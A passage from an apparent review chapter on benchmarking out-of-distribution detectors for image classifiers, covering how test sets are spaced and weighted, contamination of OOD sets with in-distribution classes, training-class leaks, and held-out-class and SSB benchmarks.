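Agreeing on one measure would still not settle what "evenly" means. Suppose a researcher has ten test sets at distances 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. They are evenly spaced. A colleague prefers the square of the distance, which puts the sets in the same order but at different positions:

| Distance | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
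| Squared | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Five of the ten sets now lie between 0 and 0.25, and only two lie above 0.75. The colleague would ask for more data from the far end of the range. Both scales rank the sets in the same order of distance, so the order alone isn't enough to choose between the scales.

Published measures have the same ambiguity. Test sets with CLPs of −2, −4, −6 and −8 are evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale, but as probabilities they are about 13.5%, 1.8%, 0.25% and 0.03%, so three of the four are below 2%. WordNet paths of length 2, 4, 6 and 8 are also evenly spaced, but their similarity scores are 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/8, so the first gap between scores is six times the last.

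### Holes in the existing data

Most test sets come from datasets collected for another purpose, so nobody chose their distances from a given training set. Long and colleagues complain that some benchmarks are trivial while others contain practically undetectable inputs, and they blame the vague definition of semantic shift.

Winkens and colleagues' results for networks trained on CIFAR-100 show how unevenly the usual test sets cover the gap. The CLP column gives the range across the classes of each OOD set. The AUROCs are for a detector similar to Mahalanobis distance, applied to an ordinary network and to one they trained to distinguish individual images as well as classes (contrastive training).

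| OOD test set | CLP | AUROC, ordinary network | AUROC, contrastive network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 0.639 | 0.783 |
| SVHN | −8.6 to −6.4 | 0.878 | 0.956 |
| Places365 | −12.1 to −4.4 | 0.518 | 0.820 |
| Random noise | −15.1 | 0.539 | 0.999 |

Someone who tests only on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a common near and far pair, has nothing with a CLP between −6.4 and −4.5. Places365 covers that range, but with pictures of places, so objects at this distance are still missing. Places365 also spans almost eight units of CLP, so its single AUROC doesn't show how well the detector did on the classes in that range.

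The table also shows that researchers can't reliably interpolate results across a hole between test sets, at least for some networks. The ordinary network's AUROC did not rise steadily with distance. It was lower on random noise, the farthest set, than on CIFAR-10, the nearest. The contrastive network, however, scored almost perfectly on noise.

### How weights decide the winner

Benchmarks usually summarise their results as an average, and the weights in that average can determine which detector comes out on top. Suppose two detectors have these AUROCs:

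| Detector | Near | Middle | Far | Equal weights | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.797 | 0.738 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.783 | 0.760 |

B scores 0.10 higher than A on near data, A scores 0.14 higher on far data, and the two detectors tie on the middle set. A therefore wins with equal weights, and B wins when near data count for half. More generally, B wins whenever the near weight is more than 1.4 times the far weight, but the scores don't determine whether the near weight should be that large.

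Winkens and colleagues compare maximum softmax probability with a detector based on Gram matrices, which record how features in several layers vary together. On a near pairing, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, softmax scored 0.771 and the Gram detector 0.679. On a far pairing, CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the Gram detector scored higher, with 0.995 to softmax's 0.899. On a third pairing, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, softmax scored 0.864 and the Gram detector 0.790.

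Softmax has the higher plain average across the three pairings, at 0.845 to 0.821. The Gram detector would win if the far pairing had more than about 46% of the weight and the other two shared the rest equally. Adding two more far datasets on which the detectors scored as they did on SVHN would also put the Gram detector ahead, without anyone choosing a weight, because three of the five results in the plain average would then be far ones.

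Rankings of newer detectors can also depend on how the datasets are weighted, though not always as easily. *ClusterMine* (2025) compares detectors that use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, on six OOD datasets. Among the established detectors it tests, MCM, which applies maximum softmax probability to the similarities between an image and the class names, has the highest average AUROC, 0.925. A variant of Mahalanobis distance averages 0.913 but beats MCM on two datasets, NINCO (0.893 to 0.888) and ImageNet-O (0.922 to 0.913). The variant would overtake MCM on average only if those two datasets had about 76% of the weight, shared equally, so MCM's lead is fairly robust, although MCM would still be the wrong choice for inputs that resemble ImageNet-O.

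### Testing on 200 datasets

One remedy is to use many more datasets. For *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023) assembled Gbench, a collection of 200 datasets, mostly from Kaggle, a website for sharing data and holding machine-learning competitions. The subjects include butterflies, satellite images, cracks in concrete and medical scans. They wanted to predict how well a detector works on a new dataset without knowing which images are OOD, and they needed many examples to fit the prediction.

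A result on one or two datasets is weak evidence of how well a detector works. With CIFAR-10 as ID, ODIN's AUROC ranged from about 0.57 to 1.00 on 150 of the collection's datasets, so a researcher could support almost any conclusion about ODIN by choosing a few of them.

Gbench also shows that a dataset's difficulty depends on what the network was trained on. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the hardest datasets included faces, monkeys and drones, perhaps because they resemble its cats, dogs and airplanes. For networks trained on Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs, datasets with white backgrounds were hard because many of the clothing pictures have white backgrounds. Pictures of leaves were very hard for the Clothing1M networks but easy for the CIFAR-10 networks.

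Average difficulty also changed with the training data. Zhang, Deng and Zheng applied maximum softmax probability to networks trained on four other kinds of data. The average FPR@95 was 29.7% for clothing, 74.8% for faces, 86.6% for CIFAR-100 and 95.6% for medical images, although all four networks classified their own data with 71% to 73% accuracy. Researchers would therefore have to rebuild an evenly spaced collection for each training set.

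Even a large collection like Gbench is not a random sample of OOD inputs, because its contents depend on what people had uploaded. It has four datasets of traffic signs and three of brain tumours, so if each dataset counts equally, those subjects get four and three times the weight of a subject with one dataset. It also includes shrunken versions of two older image collections, and OpenOOD v1.5 found visible artefacts in resized sets of this kind.

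Some of the datasets may not be entirely OOD. When Zhang, Deng and Zheng used CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, they removed 53 datasets with overlapping classes. They don't mention doing this for CIFAR-10, although the list includes ImageNet and Caltech-101, which both contain airplanes, a CIFAR-10 class.

Zhang, Deng and Zheng concluded that feature distance is not strongly related to detection performance, so it may not be a good way to arrange the 200 datasets. They tested a related measure, the Fréchet distance, which compares the mean and spread of two datasets' features. Predictions of AUROC from this distance had a typical error of 5.9 percentage points, against 3.6 to 4.1 for their best method, which uses the distribution of the detector's own scores. However, the reported error of the Fréchet predictions is identical for all four detectors they tested, which would be unlikely if they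 had evaluated each one separately.

### Tuning on one set, testing on another

Shafaei and colleagues address a different problem, the overoptimistic results that come from tuning a detector on the same kind of OOD data as the test uses. Their protocol, OD-test, uses three datasets at a time:

1. The researcher trains the underlying model on the ID dataset.
2. A second dataset serves as sample outliers. The researcher uses it to set the detector's threshold and any other adjustable values.
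3. A third dataset, which the detector has not met before, provides the test outliers.
4. The researcher repeats the procedure with every permitted combination and averages the accuracies.

Each test has equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The outliers came from seven image datasets and two kinds of random noise, and each method was tested on the same 308 combinations.

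A control experiment by Shafaei and colleagues shows why the third dataset matters. They trained an ordinary classifier to separate the ID images from the sample outliers. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% with the third. They argue that a larger set of sample outliers would not fix this, because some inputs will always be unlike any in the set. ODIN was the best of their detectors on larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%. These results date from 2018, before several of the stronger detectors existed, but the argument for a separate tuning set does not depend on how good the detectors are.

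The protocol prevents a detector from succeeding only because it has learned to recognise one outlier dataset. Shafaei and colleagues warn that it is less effective if the second and third datasets are alike. They average over many combinations, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Some of their combinations can pair one kind of random noise with the other.

OD-test also doesn't settle how to space or weight the test sets. It has no measure of distance, and Shafaei and colleagues judge how hard a pairing is by how well detectors separate it, so their judgment depends on the detectors. The final average weights every combination equally, so adding another collection of small photographs would make the result depend more on performance on small photographs.

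Shafaei and colleagues leave users to account for how common OOD inputs are and how much harm each error does. A hospital could take those figures from its own records of unusual cases and faulty scans, and use them to weight a detector's separate results on near and far data. The average would be meaningful for that hospital, but one with different patients or scanners would need its own.

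## How do familiar classes end up in the test sets?

Even with the right weights, the hospital's average would be wrong if some of the images labelled OOD showed familiar classes. The presence of ID content in a test set labelled OOD is called contamination. It is common in published benchmarks and usually makes good detectors look worse than they are.

### Overlapping labels, stray objects and shared sources

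Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, distinguish two kinds of contamination in test sets for ImageNet-1K. Contamination is categorical when a class in the OOD dataset is the same as an ID class or a part of it. For example, the class "hayfield" in Places, a set of scene photographs, overlaps with the ImageNet-1K class "hay", but checking for identical names doesn't reveal this. A hierarchy such as WordNet shows that "king vulture" belongs under the ID class "vulture", but it doesn't help with "police dog". WordNet puts "police dog" neither above nor below any other dog class, although most pictures in that class show German shepherds, an ImageNet-1K class.

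Incidental contamination comes from objects that are in a picture but not in its label. A picture labelled "table knife" may also show a plate, and many pictures in the "striped" class of Textures, a set of surface patterns, show zebras. Plates and zebras are both ImageNet-1K classes. Comparing labels can't find these cases, so someone has to look at the images.

House numbers are easy to distinguish from the CIFAR-10 classes. Near-OOD images, however, have to come from classes related to the training classes, where names overlap and familiar objects often appear in the background. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that labels are much more likely to overlap in near-OOD sets than in far-OOD ones.

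Familiar classes are also more likely to end up in a test set when it shares a source with the training data. Five of the test sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues examined come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. The other classes in ImageNet-21K include close relatives, parents and near-duplicates of the thousand training classes.

Deliberately choosing hard images can make contamination worse. ImageNet-O, one of these five sets, includes only images that a classifier confidently assigned to an ImageNet-1K class. The classifier may be confident because the image really does show that class, so this selection favours contaminated images unless someone removes them afterwards.

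### An audit of 400 images per test set

Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each of the commonly used test sets and looked for objects from any of the thousand ImageNet-1K classes. They ignored unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample. These are some of their results:

| Test set | Contents | Images showing an ID class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Places | Scenes | 59.5% |
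| Species | Plants, animals and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes far from the ID classes in WordNet | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes close to the ID classes in WordNet | 41.6% |
| Textures | Surface patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that fooled a classifier | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Images that people had individually marked as OOD | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 selected plant species | 2.5% |

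With 400 images, the sampling error is at most about five percentage points either way, so it cannot explain the contamination in the first four sets.

The figures only partly support the idea that test sets closer to the training data are more contaminated. Choosing classes with distant labels does little to keep stray familiar objects out of the images. SSB-easy is more contaminated than SSB-hard, although its classes are farther from the training classes in WordNet. Places consists of scenes rather than objects, but ImageNet-1K has a few scene classes, such as "seashore", and a wide view can include many objects.

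The percentages also depend on Bitterwolf and colleagues' strict definition, which counts an image as ID if it shows an ID object anywhere, even in the background. By this rule, the athlete in a T-shirt is ID. Someone who counted only the main subject of each picture would find less contamination.

In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues had described their ImageNet test sets, including 10,000 pictures from Species, as carefully curated to exclude ID classes, but the audit contradicts this. The largest group in Species is fungi, which largely coincides with the ImageNet-1K class "mushroom". Zhang and colleagues no longer list Species among the test sets of OpenOOD v1.5, but their near-OOD group for ImageNet-1K includes SSB-hard, in which the audit had found 41.6% of images to be ID.

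### What contamination does to AUROC

AUROC is the average over the OOD set of a(x), the share of ID inputs that score higher than the OOD input x. Suppose that a share c of this set is contaminated and that the contaminated images score like ordinary ID images. Of two random ID images, each is equally likely to have the higher score, so a(x) averages 1/2 over the contaminated part. Over the rest it averages A, the true AUROC. Therefore

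measured AUROC = (1 − c)A + c/2

For two detectors with true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.85, this gives:

| Share contaminated, c | Better detector | Worse detector | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.850 | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | 0.928 | 0.833 | 0.095 |
| 0.2 | 0.860 | 0.780 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.675 | 0.050 |

The loss is c(A − 1/2), so a better detector loses more and the gap between two detectors shrinks. Even a perfect detector can score only 1 − c/2, which is about 0.70 on Places.

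FPR@95 changes in a similar way. The threshold accepts 95% of ID images, so it also accepts about 95% of the ID images that contaminate the OOD test set. If F is the true value and c is the contaminated fraction of the test set, the measured value is (1 − c)F + 0.95c. A perfect detector (F = 0) would appear to miss 54% of the OOD images in Species.

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect by removing the contaminated images from their samples. With a Vision Transformer, the FPR@95 on Species fell by 25.6 percentage points for maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 for Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The formula predicts a larger fall for the better detector, and Mahalanobis distance with a pretrained Vision Transformer performed best in their later tests on clean images. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent misses on Species were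 images that contained an ID object.

As long as the contaminated images score like ID data for both detectors, the better one stays ahead. But a weak network may not recognise the ID object at all. Let m be the average of a(x) over the contaminated images, so that

measured AUROC = (1 − c)A + cm

Suppose c is 0.3. A strong detector with A = 0.95 recognises the ID objects, so its m is 0.5 and its measured score is 0.815. A weaker detector with A = 0.90 overlooks many of these objects, which raises its m to 0.7 and gives it a higher measured score of 0.84.

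Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a picture of a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet-1K class, with oranges in the background. A Vision Transformer recognised the oranges, which are an ID class, confidently enough that the detector accepted the image. ResNet-50, an older network, guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so the detector flagged it. The benchmark counts the first result as a mistake and the second as a success. A user who wanted to identify the animal might agree, but the image is ID by the benchmark's own rule.

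### CIFAR dogs and ImageNet dogs

Two years before the audit, Yang and colleagues relabelled the usual test sets for CIFAR in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, because they objected to asking a detector to separate CIFAR dogs from ImageNet dogs. First they moved whole classes to the ID side. For example, Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, has breeds such as Chihuahua and golden retriever that match the CIFAR-10 class "dog". Then they searched the remaining classes for individual pictures with ID content.

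With CIFAR-10 as the training set, they moved 1,207 of the 10,000 Tiny-ImageNet images, 1,305 of the 36,500 scene photographs from Places365, and 2 of the 10,000 from LSUN, another scene collection. Here the object pictures, which are nearer to CIFAR-10, were much more contaminated than the scenes. With CIFAR-100, which has more classes to overlap with, the numbers rose to 2,502 for Tiny-ImageNet, 2,727 for Places365 and 2,429 for LSUN.

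On the new benchmark, detectors that had looked almost perfect did badly. ODIN's AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet fell from 0.998 to 0.888. But Yang and colleagues had also changed which images they used and how they shrank them to CIFAR's size. Their appendix gives the results after each change:

| Cumulative change | ODIN, AUROC | ODIN, FPR@95 | Energy, AUROC | Energy, FPR@95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
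| Original test images | 0.998 | 0.5% | 0.995 | 1.6% |
| Validation images instead | 0.973 | 14.3% | 0.959 | 22.8% |
| Smoother resizing | 0.883 | 49.9% | 0.902 | 45.6% |
| Relabelling | 0.888 | 55.0% | 0.904 | 50.6% |

Relabelling raised FPR@95 by about five percentage points and hardly affected AUROC. Changing the resizing method caused the largest drop. The original method had left the Tiny-ImageNet pictures grainy, and the detectors had evidently relied on the grain. The fall from 0.998 to 0.888 is therefore good evidence that detectors respond to superficial differences, but it doesn't measure the effect of contamination.

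Relabelling the 1,207 dogs, cats and other familiar objects changed the AUROC only slightly. If these images had scored like CIFAR images, the formula with c = 0.12 would put ODIN's true AUROC at about 0.94, and relabelling should have raised the measured value to that level, but it stayed below 0.89. ODIN apparently still gave many of these images lower scores than CIFAR images of the same classes, which is the behaviour Yang and colleagues had objected to.

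The first version of OpenOOD reused this relabelling. For the CIFAR-10 benchmark, Yang and colleagues removed the 1,207 images from Tiny-ImageNet, instead of moving them to the ID side, and removed 1,305 from Places365. They report the same 1,305 removals from Places365 for CIFAR-100, although the earlier relabelling had found 2,727 Places365 images with CIFAR-100 classes. If that description is accurate, at least 1,422 contaminated images remained, about 4% of the set. By the formula, this would lower a true AUROC of 0.80 by about 0.01.

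### Building a clean set by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult test set requires checking the images by hand, because an automatic filter would have to solve the same detection problem that the set is meant to test. They inspected every image in a new set themselves and called it NINCO, for "No ImageNet Class Objects".

They began with candidate classes, more than half of them from Species, and checked the definitions in WordNet, Wikipedia and the taxonomy of iNaturalist, a website for wildlife observations. A candidate had to fall outside every keyword of every ImageNet-1K class. The Sumatran orangutan failed because one ImageNet class has "orangutan" as a keyword, even though the Latin name in the same entry refers only to the Bornean species. The northern elephant seal passed because ImageNet's sea lion class does not cover it.

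They then went through the images one by one, with a Vision Transformer's five best guesses displayed next to each as a reminder of the thousand ID classes. They removed every image with an ID object, even a partly visible one, along with unclear images and those that didn't show the named OOD object. This left 5,879 images in 64 classes. They also released 2,715 OOD images from their cleaned samples of the older test sets.

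Some classes in NINCO are still very hard. The best combination overall, Mahalanobis distance with a Vision Transformer, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals and 91% of the cat-faced spiders. Contamination can't explain these errors. Classifiers often confuse the fur seals with sea lions, but the fur seals are recognisable in principle, since a classifier trained on the finer labels of ImageNet-21K identified 92% of them correctly.

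Removing unclear images makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the inputs closest to the border. Such images can be common. Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined 2,597 images from the ImageNet-1K validation set that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any class. Two annotators judged each image with the help of reverse image search and a language model's description, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They could not settle on a label for 980 of the images. The earlier project had marked 474 images as showing no ImageNet-1K class, but the new annotators found that 197 of these did show one. We would expect disagreements like these from the sorites argument.

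The same check found contamination in the opposite direction. The annotators found no ImageNet-1K class in 655 (1.3%) of the 50,000 images that researchers normally treat as ID. One of the 655 shows a fish called a Denison barb but has the label "electric ray".

Researchers have responded to the 2023 audit in different ways. *COSTARR* (2025), which proposes a detector, leaves test sets with more than 20% contamination out of its main results. It also presents more ID images from Places and from SUN, another scene collection. These are images on which two detectors disagreed, so they confirm that the problem exists but don't measure how common it is. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) reports the same problem in object detection, where the OOD images of an existing benchmark contained ID objects such as dining tables, which broke the benchmark's own rule. *ICONIC-444* (2026) offers a new collection of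 3.1 million industrial images, each centred on an object, and describes it as free of contamination.

### When the "OOD" class was in the training data

In a more extreme case, a benchmark uses one of the model's own training classes as the OOD class. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports such a leak, found while testing a detector on Tobacco, a collection of scanned documents. The detector switches off parts of the network at random, records the effect in 77 numbers and computes their Mahalanobis distance from those of the training documents. Its AUROC on a near-OOD class was 0.326, well below chance, yet a linear probe separated this class perfectly from the ID documents.

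The near-OOD class was memos, which the network had learned to recognise in training. The detector's reference data for "familiar" documents also included memos. Balachandran retrained the network without memos and removed them from the reference data, which raised the AUROC to 0.911. With the original network, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.936 when the OOD class was advertisements, which the network had never seen.

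The formula for contamination doesn't fully explain the AUROC of 0.326. If the whole OOD set scores like ID data, c is 1 and the AUROC should be 0.5. It can be lower because ID classes don't all score alike. Suppose there are K ID classes of equal size, and each in turn is treated as the OOD class and compared with the others. For any two classes i and j, the probabilities that i scores higher and that j scores higher add up to 1, leaving ties aside. Both probabilities enter the K AUROCs with equal weight, so the average AUROC is exactly 1/2. Unless every class is at 1/2, some must be below it. These are the classes that the detector scores as most typical, such as a compact class near the centre of the training data.

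Balachandran's controlled experiments fit this explanation. In 20 deliberate leaks with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.25 to 0.76 and averaged 0.50.

However, an AUROC below chance doesn't prove a leak. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) held out each class of CIFAR-10 in turn and fitted three simple detectors to the pixels of the other nine. Although the held-out class was new to the detectors, 43% of the AUROCs were below 0.5. Some new classes lie in the middle of the familiar ones, while unusual examples of the familiar classes lie farther out. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC above 0.5 for those new classes but push it below 0.5 for the others, and no one can know in advance which kind a deployed detector will encounter.

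Balachandran proposes a diagnostic to tell leaks from classes that are merely hard. It flags a test set if both of these hold:

1. A linear probe separates the OOD class from the ID data with an AUROC of at least 0.95.
2. The better of Mahalanobis distance and KNN has an AUROC below 0.65.

The reasoning is that a leaked class is easy for the probe to separate from the others because training has already taught the network to do so. A hard new class should be difficult for the probe as well. In tests on four networks, the diagnostic flagged 18 of the 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 clean test sets. In both missed leaks, the leaked class was "cat", which lies at the edge of the training features.

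Balachandran then audited 24 standard pairings of a network with an OOD dataset. The diagnostic flagged only one, a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10, where the probe scored 0.953 and the better detector scored 0.635. This was a false alarm, because the pairing is hard but has no leak. Balachandran concluded that using a separate dataset as OOD does not normally put a training class into the OOD set in this way.

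The evidence for the diagnostic is weaker than these counts suggest. The first condition made no difference in any image test, because the probe's average AUROC was above 0.95 in every case where the second condition held. It mattered for only one text class, posts about Mac hardware, which were hard to detect even though they were not a leak. The diagnostic also did poorly on the leak that prompted it, flagging the memos in only two of five runs when Balachandran applied it to the network's ordinary features.

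The diagnostic also can't detect the kind of contamination Bitterwolf and colleagues found. STL-10, one of the OOD datasets in the audit, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. The better detector reached AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.77 on it with the two CIFAR-10 networks, so the diagnostic didn't flag it. Balachandran counts this as correct because the detectors' reference data contained no STL-10 images. But if nine tenths of the images show ID classes, even a perfect detector should reach only about 0.55. The higher scores suggest that the detectors were responding to visual differences between the two collections. The audit also left out the ImageNet test sets, where Bitterwolf and colleagues had found the worst contamination.

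A more reliable check for a leak is to remove the suspected class from the detector's reference data, without retraining the network, and measure again. Balachandran did this for all 20 deliberate leaks, and the better detector's AUROC rose to between 0.81 and 1.00. The check worked less well on the original detector's 77 numbers, where three of five classes still looked like leaks after their removal. For that detector, only retraining the network without the class was reliable.

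## How are near test sets made from existing labelled data?

The simplest way to make a near-OOD test set is to leave one class out of training. Balachandran's most reliable check for a leak used the same method, retraining the network without the suspected class. For example, a researcher trains a classifier on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tests whether a detector flags images of the tenth. The held-out images come from the same collection as the training images, so the detector can't rely on differences in image preparation between collections.

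### Holding out one class at a time

In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2020) recommended this as the default test for object recognition. They argued that a detector should flag new kinds of object but not a change of camera or image compression. Tests that treat one dataset as normal and another as anomalous mix the two kinds of change, and they suspected that the field was only getting better at detecting the quirks of particular datasets.

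Because AUROC doesn't reflect how rare OOD inputs are, they measured average precision instead. A detector flags inputs from least to most familiar, and average precision is the mean of the precision at each OOD input, where precision is the share of flagged inputs so far that are OOD. In the earlier example with four ID and four OOD inputs, the precisions are 1, 1, 1 and 4/6, so the average precision is 0.917. With nine copies of each ID input, the last precision drops to 4/22 and the average precision to 0.795, while the AUROC stays at 0.875. A detector that guesses at random has an average precision of about the share of OOD inputs, which is 0.10 when one of CIFAR-10's ten classes is held out.

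Results from a deliberately crude detector support their complaint about the usual tests. The detector models CIFAR-10 pixel values with three Gaussians and flags images with unlikely values, so it has no information about objects. Its average precision was between 0.968 and 0.998 on four of five standard OOD sets, but it averaged 0.112 on held-out CIFAR-10 classes, which is barely better than guessing.

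Maximum softmax probability and ODIN did better than that, but their results depended heavily on which class was missing:

| Held-out class | Average precision, maximum softmax probability | Average precision, ODIN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deer | 0.491 | 0.530 |
| Bird | 0.466 | 0.506 |
| Airplane | 0.433 | 0.482 |
| Frog | 0.409 | 0.422 |
| Cat | 0.381 | 0.390 |
| Horse | 0.362 | 0.368 |
| Ship | 0.284 | 0.306 |
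| Truck | 0.272 | 0.280 |
| Dog | 0.254 | 0.244 |
| Automobile | 0.141 | 0.135 |

The accuracy of the networks doesn't explain the differences, since each correctly labelled between 95.6% and 97.1% of images from its nine remaining classes. Automobiles are probably hard to detect because the network was trained on trucks and classifies cars as trucks. But resemblance to a remaining class is only part of the explanation, because trucks resemble cars just as closely and were about twice as easy to detect.

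Differences this large make a single held-out class a poor basis for a benchmark. A paper that held out only deer would report a score three and a half times as high as one that held out only automobiles. For this reason, Ahmed and Courville advise against relying on one split and average over all ten. They also discourage the reverse arrangement, with one class as ID and the other nine as OOD, because practical one-class problems usually involve small variations of the same object.

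CIFAR-10 classes are still fairly different from one another, and many applications, such as identifying species, need finer distinctions. Ahmed and Courville therefore picked five families of related ImageNet classes and repeated the procedure within each. When they checked the images by hand, they found that the "leaf beetle" and "ladybug" classes sometimes overlapped. Both classes were in a beetle family that they did not use in the end.

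| Family | Classes | Guessing | Average precision, maximum softmax probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hounds | 12 | 0.083 | 0.239 |
| Cars | 10 | 0.100 | 0.215 |
| Snakes | 9 | 0.111 | 0.186 |
| Spiders | 6 | 0.167 | 0.212 |
| Fungi | 6 | 0.167 | 0.426 |

The spider score is only about a quarter above its guessing level, so this network could barely detect unfamiliar spiders. The car score is similar, but it is more than twice its own guessing level.

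Better accuracy on familiar classes doesn't necessarily improve detection of new ones. When Ahmed and Courville also trained the CIFAR-10 networks to predict how far an image had been rotated, accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.8% and average precision in detection rose from 0.349 to 0.402. Hiding a random patch near the centre of each training image instead raised accuracy to 96.3% but lowered average precision to 0.344. They took this as a warning that training tricks can improve accuracy at the expense of anomaly detection. But the drop of 0.005 is within the variation between their training runs, so the experiment shows only that detection didn't improve.

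The main drawback of holding out classes is that the network tested is different from the one in use. Someone who has downloaded a ten-class model would have to train ten new models, each with one class left out, and the results would describe those models instead of the original.

### Splitting families of classes

Unlike the hold-one-out procedure, the two benchmarks described in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* guarantee that the training set contains a class closely related to the missing one.

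The smaller one uses CIFAR-100's own hierarchy of 20 superclasses with five classes each. The superclass "flowers", for example, consists of orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. The researchers randomly chose two classes from each superclass for training and used the other three as near-OOD. The 40 training classes, called CIFAR-40, have 18,000 training images and 4,000 test images. The 60 near-OOD classes, called CIFAR-60, have 6,000 test images, and each class shares a superclass with two training classes.

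The larger benchmark divides the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K with the help of WordNet:

1. The 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, at their original resolution, become the ID set, ImageNet-200. It has 250,000 training images and 10,000 test images.
2. For each ID class, the researchers go up one step in WordNet to its parent and collect the other ImageNet-1K classes below that parent. "Plunger" is an ID class and its parent is "hand tool", so "can opener" becomes a candidate.
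3. They draw 200 of these candidates at random as the near-OOD set, with 10,000 images, and discard the other candidates, of which there must have been 206.
4. The remaining 394 classes form a separate pool of outliers for tuning detectors or for training them.

The far-OOD sets come from other collections of food, objects and scenes. To keep these sets far-OOD, the researchers deleted every class whose name matched an ImageNet-1K class or a close relative of one in WordNet. This left only 32 of 101 food classes and 82 of 365 scene classes. For CIFAR-40, the far-OOD sets are house numbers, scenes, textures and random noise, and the researchers used WordNet only to check for overlaps.

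The table gives AUROCs for three of the ten or so methods compared. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of five networks. Outlier Exposure also trains the network on the pool of outliers, with equal probability for every class as the target.

| Training set | Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD sets, lowest to highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-40 | Maximum softmax probability | 0.722 | 0.705 to 0.749 |
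| CIFAR-40 | Deep ensemble | 0.755 | 0.726 to 0.950 |
| CIFAR-40 | Outlier Exposure | 0.711 | 0.809 to 0.977 |
| ImageNet-200 | Maximum softmax probability | 0.775 | 0.807 to 0.833 |
| ImageNet-200 | Deep ensemble | 0.791 | 0.807 to 0.870 |
| ImageNet-200 | Outlier Exposure | 0.792 | 0.813 to 0.848 |

With ImageNet-200, near-OOD was harder than far-OOD for all three methods. With CIFAR-40, maximum softmax probability did about equally badly on both, so closeness in meaning made no visible difference. The network was weak in general, with 74% accuracy, and was overconfident on some far data too. For texture images, it put most of its probability on one training class, "forest".

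Outlier Exposure greatly improved far-OOD detection on CIFAR-40 but not near-OOD detection. This is less surprising given that the researchers had removed 42 Tiny-ImageNet classes from the outlier pool because they matched a CIFAR-100 class or were a subclass of one, such as "school bus". The network therefore trained on few outliers that resembled the near-OOD classes.

Classes that are close in WordNet can look very different, as a plunger and a can opener do. CIFAR-40 is also a single random draw of 40 classes. The researchers trained five networks on it, which shows how much results vary between training runs but not how much they would vary with a different draw. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that variation between draws could be large for individual classes, although averaging over 60 classes should reduce it.

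### Easy and hard splits

The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) divides unfamiliar classes by difficulty in advance. The SSB-easy and SSB-hard sets in the contamination audit come from it. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) used SSB in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* because they considered small datasets without an explicit taxonomy, such as CIFAR, unsuitable for defining semantic shift.

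A class can be treated as a function of certain attributes. For example, the shape of the beak helps determine a bird's species, whereas other attributes can vary freely within a species. On this view, a new species can be a new combination of entirely familiar attributes.

The bird part of SSB splits the 200 species in the CUB dataset into "seen" species for training and "unseen" species for testing. It then compares the visual attributes of each unseen species with those of the seen species, and labels the more similar ones hard and the others easy. Two other parts do the same for car and aircraft models. The ImageNet part has two sets, SSB-easy and SSB-hard, which researchers can use to test a standard ImageNet classifier without retraining it.

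Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks and scored images by their largest logit, without applying softmax. The AUROCs were as follows:

| Part of SSB | Easy | Hard | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.751 | 0.052 |
| Birds | 0.883 | 0.793 | 0.090 |
| Cars | 0.940 | 0.822 | 0.118 |
| Aircraft | 0.907 | 0.826 | 0.081 |

The hard classes were harder in all four parts. The difference was smallest for ImageNet. This may be partly because the audit found more familiar objects in the easy ImageNet set than in the hard one, which lowers the easy score more. The order doesn't hold for every detector. ODIN's AUROC on ImageNet was slightly lower for the easy classes (0.746) than for the hard ones (0.753), though on birds it was higher for the easy classes (0.862) than for the hard ones (0.739).

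Wang and colleagues also tried Outlier Exposure with pictures of places as outliers. The AUROC hardly changed on hard ImageNet classes, where it was 0.756 after training, and fell from 0.793 to 0.738 on hard bird species. Training on unrelated outliers had also done little for near-OOD classes in CIFAR-40.

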